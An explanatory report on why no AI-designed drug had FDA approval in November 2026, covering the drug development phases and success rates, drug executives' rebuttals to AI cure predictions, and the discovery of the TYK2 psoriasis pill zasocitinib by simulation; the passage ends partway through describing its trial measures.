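# No AI-designed drug had FDA approval in November 2026: the drugmakers' claim and the clinical record behind it

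## How a drug reaches FDA approval and where AI enters

In November 2026, several drug-company executives disputed predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) would cure most major diseases within a decade, and one called such claims "complete BS" (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, had never approved an AI-designed drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked on 18 November.

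FDA approval is the agency's decision that a drug is safe and effective enough to be sold for a stated use. The process leading to approval usually takes 10 to 15 years, according to an estimate by PhRMA, the industry's US trade group, cited in 凤凰网's *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. Most drugs that start the process never finish it, whether people or AI designed them. A hypothetical pill for chronic kidney disease shows where the time goes and where candidates are dropped.

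### From a protein to a pill

Drug development begins with a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug acts on to change a disease. Suppose researchers notice that failing kidneys contain too much of a certain enzyme. They switch off its gene in cells and in mice, and they check whether people who carry a weak version of the gene have kidneys that last longer. This evidence can be strong, but only a trial in patients can show whether blocking the enzyme treats the disease. The enzyme may rise because the kidney is failing, in which case blocking it will do nothing. Santoro (2026), writing on the economics of AI drug discovery, separates two ways for a drug to fail: the molecule is wrong, or the biological bet behind it is wrong. Choosing the wrong target is the second kind of failure.

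Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the enzyme. Traditionally, they test a large library of compounds and keep the few that bind to the enzyme, usually weakly. To turn one of these into a medicine, they make variants, test them and use the results to design the next batch. The molecule has to bind tightly to the enzyme without affecting similar ones. It also has to survive the gut and the liver, and stay in the blood long enough to work as a once-a-day pill. A change that improves one of these properties often worsens another, so the cycle repeats many times. According to Santoro, it usually takes four to six years to get from the choice of target to a molecule ready for its first safety tests.

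The resulting molecule is a candidate. It is a small molecule, rather than an antibody or a vaccine, because chemists can synthesize it and press it into a tablet. Researchers then test it in animals to find which organs it harms and at what dose, so that they can set the first human dose well below that level. These studies are usually not very large, but they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*.

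Estimates of how many compounds are dropped before human trials are rough. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) reports that some 5,000 to 10,000 compounds drop out along the way. Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process*, which adapts an undated PhRMA chart, reports that of 5,000 compounds entering evaluation, five reach human trials and one wins approval. Both count compounds, many of which chemists discard after a single test, so neither gives the odds for a serious project. The PhRMA chart's rate of one approval for every five drugs in trials is also too high by current standards, at about three times the rate in recent data.

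Before testing the kidney pill in people, its developer must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, lists the contents: animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials, and any earlier results in people. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, for example if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the application contains too little information about that risk. Holds are rare. At this stage the FDA is judging only whether it is reasonable to try the pill in people.

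### Trials in people and the FDA's review

In Phase 1, a small group of people takes the pill for the first time. Most are healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs usually go straight to patients with that cancer. Doctors adjust the dose, measure how the body handles the drug and watch for acute side effects. A pill for kidney disease can do well in this phase even if it doesn't treat the disease.

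Phase 2 tests the drug in people who have the disease. For the kidney pill, researchers might check whether less protein leaks into the urine, an early sign that the organ is under less strain. The FDA cautions that these trials are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial; developers use them to learn more about safety and to plan the next phase. But Phase 2 is often the first test of whether targeting the enzyme helps patients, and more programs end here than at any later step.

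Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients. Patients are typically assigned at random to the pill or to a placebo or an existing drug, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are getting. The developer chooses one main measurement in advance, called the primary endpoint, which for this pill could be the loss of kidney function over two years. A slow disease needs a long trial even if the molecule was found quickly. If the pill misses the primary endpoint, the trial has failed, even if other measurements look encouraging. Because Phase 3 treats more patients for longer, it also reveals side effects that are too rare or too slow to appear in earlier phases.

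The developer then files a new drug application (NDA), which contains all the animal and human data, according to a Florida Department of Health fact sheet. (The equivalent for antibodies and vaccines is a biologics license application, or BLA.) Under the FDA's guide, the application should include adequate data from two large controlled trials, though US law also permits approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. For a new molecule, it then aims to decide on approval within ten months under standard review, or within six under priority review, which is for drugs that may offer a significant improvement.

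The table shows the FDA's figures for the size and length of each phase, along with two sets of pass rates. One set is from the FDA, and the other is from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis of the Biomedtracker database by Citeline, the data company that owns it.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Share moving on, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) | Share moving on (FDA) |
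|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% | 25–30% |
| FDA review | No new trial | 10 months (standard), after acceptance | 91.8% | No figure |
| Phase 1 to approval | | | 6.7% | No figure |

The two sets give nearly the same share of drugs that get through all three phases, roughly 6 or 7 in 100, but they differ on where the others fail. That difference affects how AI's results are judged. If 75% of a company's candidates pass Phase 1, its record looks ordinary compared with the FDA's 70% and exceptional compared with the other set's 47.3%.

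Chancellor's rates are better base rates than the FDA guide's, meaning the shares of all candidates, however discovered, that pass each stage. They cover 10,954 development programs over a stated period and include the FDA's review, while the guide gives neither a period nor a source for its percentages. An earlier industry study from the same database put the overall rate at 7.9% for 2011–2020. Using that study instead would change little, but Chancellor's data is closer to the years in which AI-derived candidates entered trials.

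Chancellor's numbers also have limits. Each program is one drug for one disease, so a drug in trials for three cancers counts three times. Companies often drop drugs with poor commercial prospects, so a program that stops has not always failed medically. The Phase 1 rate has also fallen, from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies enrolling more patients in Phase 1 and looking for early signs of efficacy, which lets them abandon weak drugs before the expensive trials. The odds also vary by disease. From Phase 1, a kidney drug has a 6.4% chance of approval, close to the average, while a skin drug has a 17.0% chance and a respiratory drug 4.5%.

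A drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. That is longer than the phases in the table add up to, partly because months can pass between the end of one trial and the start of the next. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that these gaps are growing and, along with longer trials, helped slow development in 2025. At the typical pace, a pill that entered Phase 1 in 2023 would finish its trials around 2030.

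### Four places where AI can enter

AI can help find the target by analysing genetic data, measurements of gene activity in diseased tissue and the published literature, then ranking the proteins most likely to drive the disease. Novartis, the Swiss drugmaker, credits AI tools with helping it find five priority targets for kidney drugs, according to 凤凰网. Santoro regards finding targets as the harder problem for AI, because the data on what causes disease are sparse and noisy, while the rules of chemistry are well understood. Success here would also matter most, because so many drugs fail in Phase 2.

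Once a developer has chosen a target, it can use a generative model to propose new molecules. The model learns from known compounds, and chemists then use further predictions to filter its proposals and synthesize the few that remain. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) describes a Novartis project on Huntington's disease in which researchers generated 15 million potential compounds by computer and made about 60 of them in the laboratory. Those 60 still had to go through the same tests as any other compound.

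Optimization starts from an existing molecule. The software predicts how a small change will affect binding, absorption or toxicity, so chemists make fewer unsuccessful variants. According to 凤凰网, Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, told Reuters that AI had cut the number of its design-make-test cycles from about eight to three, and the length of each cycle from eight weeks to four. That would reduce about 64 weeks of work to 12. In practice, generating and optimizing overlap, because a generative model can also propose variants of a known compound.

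The fourth use is repurposing, in which AI matches an existing drug to a disease it wasn't developed to treat. If the kidney pill had first been developed for arthritis, its developer would already have safety data from people and might skip some early work. The developer would still have to run phases 2 and 3, because a drug that treats arthritis may not treat kidney disease.

Roland describes a set of clinical programs at young biotechnology companies with verified AI involvement. The largest share used AI to design the molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and only a handful did both. A small share used it to choose the disease or patient group for a molecule, which is close to repurposing.

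Drugmakers also use AI later in the process. Sanofi, the French drugmaker, reports that AI let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, and Pfizer uses AI to summarize safety reports. These uses can save time or money even if AI played no part in designing the drug.

### Physics-based simulation and the meaning of "AI-designed"

One widespread computer method fits awkwardly into this scheme. Free energy perturbation estimates how much more tightly one molecule binds to a protein than a close relative does. Simulating a drug drifting into a protein from scratch is slow and unreliable, so the program takes an indirect route. It gradually converts molecule A into molecule B, first inside the protein and then in water, and calculates the change in free energy each time. The difference between the two results is the difference in binding:

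ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B, in the protein) − ΔG(A→B, in water)

A negative value means that B binds more tightly. At room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding strength. The method needs a reliable structure of the protein and a starting molecule, so it is a tool for optimization. It cannot determine whether the protein was a good drug target.

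The calculation uses equations for the forces between atoms, whereas machine learning finds patterns in past data, so under a strict definition the calculation is not AI. The consultancy report *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) cites a broader FDA description of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, and a program that predicts binding arguably fits it. Many companies now combine the two methods, running the slow simulation on some molecules and using a learned model to extend the results to many more. Nimbus Therapeutics used both in discovering a psoriasis pill that the FDA is now reviewing, but its research president told the trade publication *PharmaVoice* that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use."

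The kidney pill could be called an AI drug for several reasons. AI might have picked the enzyme it targets, with chemists doing the rest by hand. If the enzyme was already well known, a generative model might have produced the molecule, or chemists might have drawn it and used software to refine it. Or the pill might be 20 years old, with AI suggesting its use for kidneys. Companies and journalists have used the term for all four kinds of drug. In the narrow sense, "AI-designed" means that a machine-learning system mainly generated or chose the molecule. That includes the pill from the generative model, may include the refined one, and excludes the other two. The broader term "AI-derived candidate" covers all four.

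The claim that no AI drug has been approved varies with the definition of an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI states that no drug "discovered or designed" by AI has full approval. IntuitionLabs quotes an industry tracker's weaker claim that no "fully AI-designed" drug has it. The word "fully" makes the claim much easier to defend, since chemists contribute to practically every drug.

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe and works, regardless of how the molecule was designed, so it does not settle which drugs count as AI-designed. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers AI results that companies submit as evidence and, as IntuitionLabs points out, excludes early drug discovery. The agency has also mentioned more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, but that figure counts filings in which AI played some part, such as analyzing trial data, rather than AI-designed drugs.

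### Approval of drugs and clearance of devices

The FDA has allowed well over a thousand AI-enabled medical devices onto the US market, most of them software for reading medical images. It reviews devices separately from drugs, and only the riskiest devices need formal approval, although headline writers often call these products "FDA-approved AI". The usual route is clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can receive authorization through a route called De Novo.

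The many AI imaging tools the FDA has authorized have no bearing on whether it has approved an AI-designed drug. A program that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan may reach hospitals after its accuracy is tested on stored images, without Phase 1, 2 or 3 trials. The FDA is reviewing the program itself, which puts no new substance into anyone's body. An AI-designed drug is a chemical, and the FDA needs evidence of what that chemical does in patients.

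## What drug executives said in November 2026

The drug executives were responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Amodei predicted rapid cures in September 2026 and again on 10 November, and the bluntest rebuttal came between the two predictions. Three of the six drug executives in the table were not chief executives.

| Date (2026) | Speaker and office | Position |
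|---|---|---|
| September | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | Curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years is possible |
| By 4 November | Jeff Leiden, executive chairman, Vertex | Such claims are "complete BS" |
| By 5 November | Pascal Soriot, chief executive, AstraZeneca | Talk of AI curing cancer is premature |
| By 5 November | George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer, Regeneron | AI will not turn 15 years of work into five |
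| 10 November | Amodei | Four kinds of disease will be "relics of the past" in under a decade |
| 11 November | David Ricks, chairman and chief executive, Eli Lilly | "Not likely" |
| 23 November | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive, Novartis, and Anthropic board member | Saving even four years per drug will take a decade |
| 4 December | Chris Boshoff, chief scientific officer, Pfizer | AI is helping, but gradually |

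### The September prediction

In September, Amodei said that curing most human diseases within five to ten years was actually possible, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026). The article, on a Chinese financial site, doesn't identify where he said this and carries a notice that AI generated the text, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the idea to an October 2024 essay in which Amodei set different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness. The essay's timeline begins only once powerful AI exists, a condition that short versions of the prediction leave out.

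Other AI leaders had made similar forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, suggested in 2025 that AI might conquer all disease in as little as ten years (赵, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期*, 2026). He has also argued that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks. His main evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Shrivastav objects in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that this advance doesn't establish that cures will follow on the same schedule. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't show whether the protein is the right target.

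Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was more tentative. "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote in a September 2025 blog post quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. He was referring to computing hardware that draws ten gigawatts of electricity. Transformer noted that the world's AI data centers already had an estimated 30 gigawatts, while cancer was still killing more than 188,000 people a week. The comparison is a little unfair, since many companies share those data centers and use them mostly for other things, but Altman gave no reason for thinking ten gigawatts would be enough.

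In August 2026, weeks before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, Amodei had already said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. "That is totally on us," he wrote. The two sides therefore agreed about the record so far. Amodei's September forecast does not contradict his admission, because it concerns the next decade.

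Drug executives had doubts before November too. In an October podcast interview with John and Patrick Collison, Ricks said that people might know only 10% of biology and that AI drug-making had a long way to go, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长* (2026). Primack and Rychlewski (2026) had expressed the same view in the title of their September Axios article, *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

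### The Wall Street Journal report

In early November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that drug executives were trying to temper talk of AI curing diseases. *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), a summary of the report dated 5 November in the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报, includes remarks by Leiden, Soriot and Yancopoulos.

Soriot made the mildest remark, saying that disease and biology are both complex and that people who say AI will cure cancer may be getting ahead of themselves. Yancopoulos objected to the timetable. He said AI will not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, or shrink a 15-year process to five years. Neither man called AI useless, and both remarks would still hold if it saved a company two or three years on every drug.

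That week, Anthropic published biology research that bears on Soriot's point. With Claude's help, researchers determined the first three-dimensional structure of a vault made in prokaryotic cells (simple cells such as bacteria). Vaults are large, hollow protein particles. Claude also helped the researchers cut the time needed to purify them from about three days to 90 minutes. But biologists first described vaults in 1986 and still have not confirmed what they do.

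Leiden went further than the other two, dismissing Amodei's September claim as "complete BS". He spoke at least six days before Anthropic released Amodei's video of 10 November. 金融界 published the remark at 10:33 a.m. on 5 November in China, which was still the evening of 4 November in New York. Some later readers could easily have taken it for a reply to the video, because Shrivastav's article of 11 November opens with the video and then has Leiden dismissing "these projections".

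### Vertex and the 50 AI companies

Leiden, a former chief executive of Vertex, was the only one of the three to cite a test as evidence. He said Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to work through its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and none had produced a viable drug. He concluded that AI does not work on its own and said any company that claimed otherwise was wrong, at least in the experience of Vertex, which had looked at most of them.

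The fifty failures deserve some weight because Vertex is a potential customer for these companies and would have profited from a success. But Leiden did not disclose when Vertex ran the test, which companies took part, what methods they used or what would have counted as success, and any of these details could change what the result means.

The date matters because AI models have improved quickly. A failure in 2019 would be weak evidence about the systems of 2026, and even a failure in 2026 would not refute a prediction about much more powerful future systems.

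Vertex may have wanted the companies to find a drug among the 10,000 compounds, or to learn from the data and design a new one. If they were searching the compounds, there may have been very little to find. The old industry chart shows one approval for every 5,000 compounds evaluated, which would imply about two approved drugs in a set of 10,000. Vertex's own chemists might already have picked those out.

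The phrase "viable drug" is just as ambiguous. If it means a candidate good enough to test in people, 50 failures out of 50 is a poor result for the AI companies. But one would usually expect failure if it means a drug that has succeeded in trials. Only 6.7% of drugs of all kinds get from Phase 1 to approval, and at that rate ten candidates have about an even chance of producing no approved drug (0.933^10 ≈ 0.50). It would also take many years to find out whether a candidate had succeeded.

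Leiden also did not mention a comparison group, such as a team of chemists given the same data and time. Without one, it is unclear how much of the result was due to the limits of AI and how much to the difficulty of the problem. His conclusion was about AI working alone, whereas most companies in the field pair software with chemists. The Vertex result is a reason to doubt firms that promise a drug from software alone, but it does not show that software is no help to chemists.

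In *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%*, published in *Fortune* on 22 November, Leiden (2026) blames drug failure on the choice of targets rather than the molecules. When he joined Vertex in 2009, the company had spent two decades on 20 programs and produced one breakthrough product, which a competitor's better treatment made obsolete within two and a half years. Vertex then confined itself to diseases where genetics or an existing drug had already validated the target.

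If Leiden is right about this, AI would have to improve the choice of target, because searching 10,000 compounds more cleverly would not fix the main problem. Nothing he disclosed suggests that Vertex asked the 50 companies to improve target choice.

### The IPO video and the replies

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the general public. Its pitch to investors included a video of about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In it Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This was a stronger claim than he had made in September, when he called such cures possible.

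Anthropic's founders were more careful in writing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) notes that their letter to investors described AI as "potentially curing" a longer list of diseases, including rare genetic ones and the major infections. The letter also described what Anthropic's products already do for drugmakers, such as cutting the time it takes to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That could be valuable to a drug company, but it doesn't shorten the trial itself.

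Replies came within hours. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies medical uses of AI, wrote that curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible, though he was "very optimistic" about what AI could do for health. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, also called it impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, suggested the more modest goal of making advanced cancer a chronic condition, as HIV now is for many people.

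Ricks replied on X on the evening of 11 November. (Chinese reports date the post to the 12th, presumably because of the time difference.) *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post in full. Marcus is a fierce critic of Anthropic, but Ricks's post is even-tempered. "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely," Ricks wrote. He described the map of biology as still largely blank and called randomized human proof "the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part of a project, which sets the schedule for the rest. He was excited about AI in his industry and expected progress to be "steady and incremental".

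The timeline supports Ricks. Ten years from the video is November 2036. Testing a drug in people typically takes seven years, so the drugs meant to end these diseases would have to enter trials by about 2029. That would leave researchers three years to identify the right targets and make the molecules, and making the molecule alone usually takes four to six years. AI might speed up this work enough. Most of the drugs would then have to succeed, although more than nine in ten currently fail, and cure the disease, which few approved medicines do.

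On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei restated his case, this time including the condition from the 2024 essay. He said progress against many diseases was too slow and it could take decades to turn a good idea into a treatment. He believed that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could bring a century of scientific and medical progress in ten years. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reported that he also warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control.

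Narasimhan gave the most detailed answer. He had joined Anthropic's board in April, according to *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026), the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's account of his interview with the *Financial Times*. He said that technology companies approach the problem as engineers, while doctors and drugmakers know how little anyone understands about the body. Novartis estimates that people understand perhaps 5% of what goes on in it. He argued that AI learns programming and language much better because people understand those subjects far more fully.

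The 5% figure and Ricks's 10% express a serious argument, that a model cannot predict well where data are missing. They are not measurements, because nobody can calculate a share of biology without knowing how much biology there is. Amodei's best answer is that AI will help scientists collect and interpret the missing data. Narasimhan said he and the AI industry disagree about how long it will take to fill that gap.

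Narasimhan hopes that within ten years AI will cut the average time from the start of research to approval from 12 years to eight. The stage before human trials now takes about four years, and AI can save up to two of them. The other two would have to come out of the eight years that follow. He also hopes to raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%, which would still leave 88% failing.

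He said that long trials will remain necessary in the meantime, but that regulators might relax their requirements if researchers showed they could reliably predict how a drug will behave in people.

Boshoff's comments appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in early December. Pfizer's goal is to get twice as many drugs through late-stage trials, according to Newsroom America, and Boshoff said AI was already helping. "This isn't solved in a day by AI," he added. Doubling that number would be a large gain for a drug company, but it would leave most of the diseases on Amodei's list uncured for a long time.

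### The source of the "no approved drug" point

None of these executives is on record as saying that the FDA had never approved an AI-designed drug. 金融界's article makes that claim about drugs "fully designed" by AI, right after a quotation from Leiden, but doesn't put it in quotation marks or attribute it to anyone. The summary in 科创板日报, which quotes or paraphrases all three executives in the *Journal*'s report, doesn't include the claim.

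Journalists were already making the claim before November. In its article on Amodei's August posts, Transformer wrote that no AI-discovered drug had reached the market, "at least not one that's been labelled as such". That qualification allows for a drug whose maker never advertised AI's role. The word "fully" also leaves room for dispute, because some people would still insist that no fully AI-designed drug had won approval even if the FDA approved the psoriasis pill it is now reviewing.

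Soriot, Yancopoulos and Ricks were talking about the complexity of biology and the length of trials. Neither the lack of an approval so far nor a single future approval would settle whether they are right.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Amodei made his boldest prediction in a video meant to sell shares. Anthropic has also bought two biotechnology companies this year, so it stands to gain directly if investors believe AI can produce drugs. Hassabis's company raised $5 billion in November, and Altman's sentence about cancer supported the case for the computing power OpenAI needs. These interests don't make the forecasts false, but they give all three men a reason to state the optimistic case without its conditions.

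Drugmakers have reasons to play down the same forecasts. If software could produce medicines cheaply, their laboratories and experience running trials would be worth less. They also negotiate prices with AI companies, and praising a product rarely helps the buyer. That month, Leiden was also promoting Vertex's own method for picking drugs.

Yet most of these companies are also paying for AI or building it. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi have partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, according to 金融界. Novartis works with Isomorphic Labs, and Pfizer has presented its own generative model, FLOWR. In January 2026, Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics. Private investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about double the 2023 figure, according to McKinsey.

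These deals make some of the skepticism more credible. Ricks called the cures unlikely even though he has a large AI investment to justify to Lilly's shareholders. Narasimhan had even less to gain from contradicting Amodei, since he sits on Anthropic's board and spoke four days after its shares began trading.

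## Zasocitinib: the candidate nearest an FDA decision

Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is now reviewing. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought it in December 2022 for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, after a successful Phase 2 trial set off a bidding war, according to BioPharma Dive. Zasocitinib is closer to approval than any other candidate in AIAIAI.FYI's tracker. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how Nimbus found it.

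### Psoriasis and the protein TYK2

About 64 million people have psoriasis, and 80–90% of them have the plaque form (Everson, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). In psoriasis, an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches on the skin. Injected antibodies such as Skyrizi and Cosentyx dominate the market, so a pill that worked about as well would sell widely.

Immune cells drive the disease by releasing signalling proteins called cytokines. According to the review *Emerging Oral Therapies for the Treatment of Psoriasis*, a cytokine binds to a receptor on a cell, and the receptor changes shape and draws in two enzymes from the Janus kinase (JAK) family. The enzymes alter the receptor so that two proteins called STATs can attach to it. The STATs then pair up, move into the nucleus and change which genes are active. The JAK family consists of JAK1, JAK2, JAK3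 and TYK2.

TYK2 passes on signals from interleukin-12, interleukin-23 and the type I interferons, all cytokines involved in psoriasis. Genetic studies of large populations and results from patients both supported TYK2 as a target, according to *Discovery of a Potent and Selective Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibitor* (Leit, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023), the Nimbus and Schrödinger teams' account of zasocitinib.

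It was difficult to block TYK2 without also blocking the other three JAK proteins. Older JAK drugs bind to the catalytic site, which carries out the enzyme's chemical reaction and is almost identical in all four proteins. These drugs have known safety problems involving the heart and blood clots. Bristol Myers Squibb instead targeted a second region, JH2, which regulates the enzyme and varies more within the family.

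In September 2022, the FDA approved Bristol's pill, Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), the first TYK2 inhibitor to win approval. The agency did not require the serious safety warnings that similar drugs carry. By the time Takeda bought zasocitinib, a drug on the market had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Nimbus had less evidence when it chose the target, but it did have the genetics and Bristol's published research.

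### How Nimbus and Schrödinger found the molecule

Nimbus began in 2009 to put computational chemistry first in the search for new molecules, its chief executive, Jeb Keiper, wrote in 2023. By then the company had worked on TYK2 for about a decade, BioPharma Dive reported. Schrödinger, which sells molecular simulation software, joined the project in 2016.

The partners first tried TYK2's catalytic site. Schrödinger reports in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* that the team proposed 4,000 molecules and scored them by simulation. Chemists made 46, and nine met the project's criteria for potency, selectivity and solubility. The resulting candidate largely spared JAK2 but was only moderately selective against JAK1 and JAK3. Related compounds worked well in rodents, according to *Potent and selective TYK2-JH1 inhibitors highly efficacious in rodent model of psoriasis*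 (2022), but none became zasocitinib.

The team switched to JH2 after Bristol's scientists published evidence that a drug binding there could be highly selective. Simulation helped the team devise two new molecular cores, the central frameworks to which chemists attach other groups. Both bound well, but the body would have handled them poorly. The team also ran a virtual screen, in which a program fitted 2.4 million commercially available compounds into computer models of JH2 and scored each fit. The screen produced three types of promising compound, and the team pursued one whose core was similar in shape and electrical properties to a core Bristol had already published.

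Within three months the team had several cores that bound JH2 at picomolar concentrations (trillionths of a mole per litre). The team then used quick calculations to eliminate variants that were unlikely to cross cell membranes or had other unsuitable properties, and slower simulations to estimate how tightly the rest would bind to TYK2 and its relatives. Schrödinger reports that the team had chosen a development candidate within two years of the switch.

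Bristol had found its starting compound by testing a chemical library in the laboratory, according to *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration*. Adding a single methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) made that compound much more selective. The two companies thus searched for a drug for the same site in quite different ways. Zasocitinib later beat Sotyktu in patients, but Nimbus had started after Bristol and could learn from its choice of site and published chemistry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Nimbus's simulations.

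### Free energy perturbation, step by step

The slower simulations used free energy perturbation, which estimates the difference in binding between two related molecules. Schrödinger calls its commercial version FEP+.

Chemists measure binding strength with the dissociation constant, K<sub>d</sub>. This is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have drug attached, so a smaller number means tighter binding. It is related to the free energy of binding, ΔG, as follows:

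ΔG = RT ln K<sub>d</sub>

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and K<sub>d</sub> is in moles per litre. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole. A tenfold change in K<sub>d</sub> changes ΔG by RT ln 10, which gives the figure of 1.4 kilocalories per mole.

To compare molecule A with a close relative, B, the program works as follows:

1. It places A in a model of the protein, usually based on a crystal structure, and surrounds both with simulated water.
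2. It sets up a series of intermediate states between A and B. If B has a methyl group where A has a hydrogen atom, the methyl group appears a little at a time. These part-formed molecules could not exist in a laboratory.
3. In each state, it simulates the movements of the atoms and repeatedly calculates how much the energy, U, would change if the molecule moved to the next state.
4. It converts those energy changes into a free energy for each step, using ΔG = −RT ln⟨exp(−ΔU/RT)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over the simulation. It then adds up the steps.
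5. It repeats the conversion in water without the protein, and subtracts the result from the first total.

The impossible intermediates don't affect the result because the change in free energy depends only on the starting and finishing states. Converting A into B and then binding B to the protein must give the same total change as binding A first and converting it there. The difference between the two conversions therefore equals the difference in binding free energy between A and B.

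Suppose A has a K<sub>d</sub> of 10 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), and converting it into B takes 3.2 kilocalories per mole in the protein and 6.0 in water. The difference is −2.8. Each 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes binding strength about tenfold, so B should bind about 100 times more tightly, with a K<sub>d</sub> near 0.1 nanomolar. Errors of around one kilocalorie per mole are common with this method and change the predicted strength about fivefold, so the true K<sub>d</sub> could easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5 nanomolar. The prediction is too rough to replace a measurement but good enough to decide which molecules to make first.

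The same calculation can predict selectivity. The program converts A into B inside TYK2 and again inside JAK1, and the difference between the two results indicates whether the change favours binding to TYK2 or JAK1. The water step is the same for both, so it cancels out.

Zasocitinib's measured K<sub>d</sub> is 0.0038 nanomolar for TYK2 and 4,975 nanomolar for JAK1, according to *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for ulcerative colitis. That is a 1.3-million-fold difference in affinity, or about 8.3 kilocalories per mole of binding energy. The review attributes the difference to a single amino acid in the binding site, which is alanine in TYK2 and the bulkier isoleucine in JAK1. Bristol's added methyl group points toward the same alanine.

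### What machine learning added

Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, according to an article in *PharmaVoice* cited by AIAIAI.FYI. This total is separate from the 2.4 million compounds in the virtual screen and the 4,000 ideas for the catalytic site.

When companies combine the two methods, they typically use a learned model to predict the slow simulation's results for many more molecules, then run the full simulation on those that look best. This lets chemists consider more options, but the model is still trained on scores calculated with physics.

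It is unclear how much difference machine learning made to zasocitinib. Schrödinger describes the virtual screen, the filters and the simulations in its account of the discovery but doesn't mention machine learning. Leit and colleagues call FEP+ "instrumental" in identifying the core and say that physics-based predictions helped them optimize it. Schrödinger sells FEP+ and has a reason to emphasize it, but it would also gain from advertising a successful use of AI. Most likely, machine learning helped to sort the candidates, and simulation and the chemists did most of the design.

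### The trials

Psoriasis trials use two main outcome measures. The Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI) combines the area of affected skin with how red, thick and scaly it is. PASI 75 means an improvement of at least 75% in this score, and PASI 100 means completely clear skin. The static Physician Global Assessment (sPGA) is a doctor's overall rating, in which 0 means clear and 1 means almost clear.

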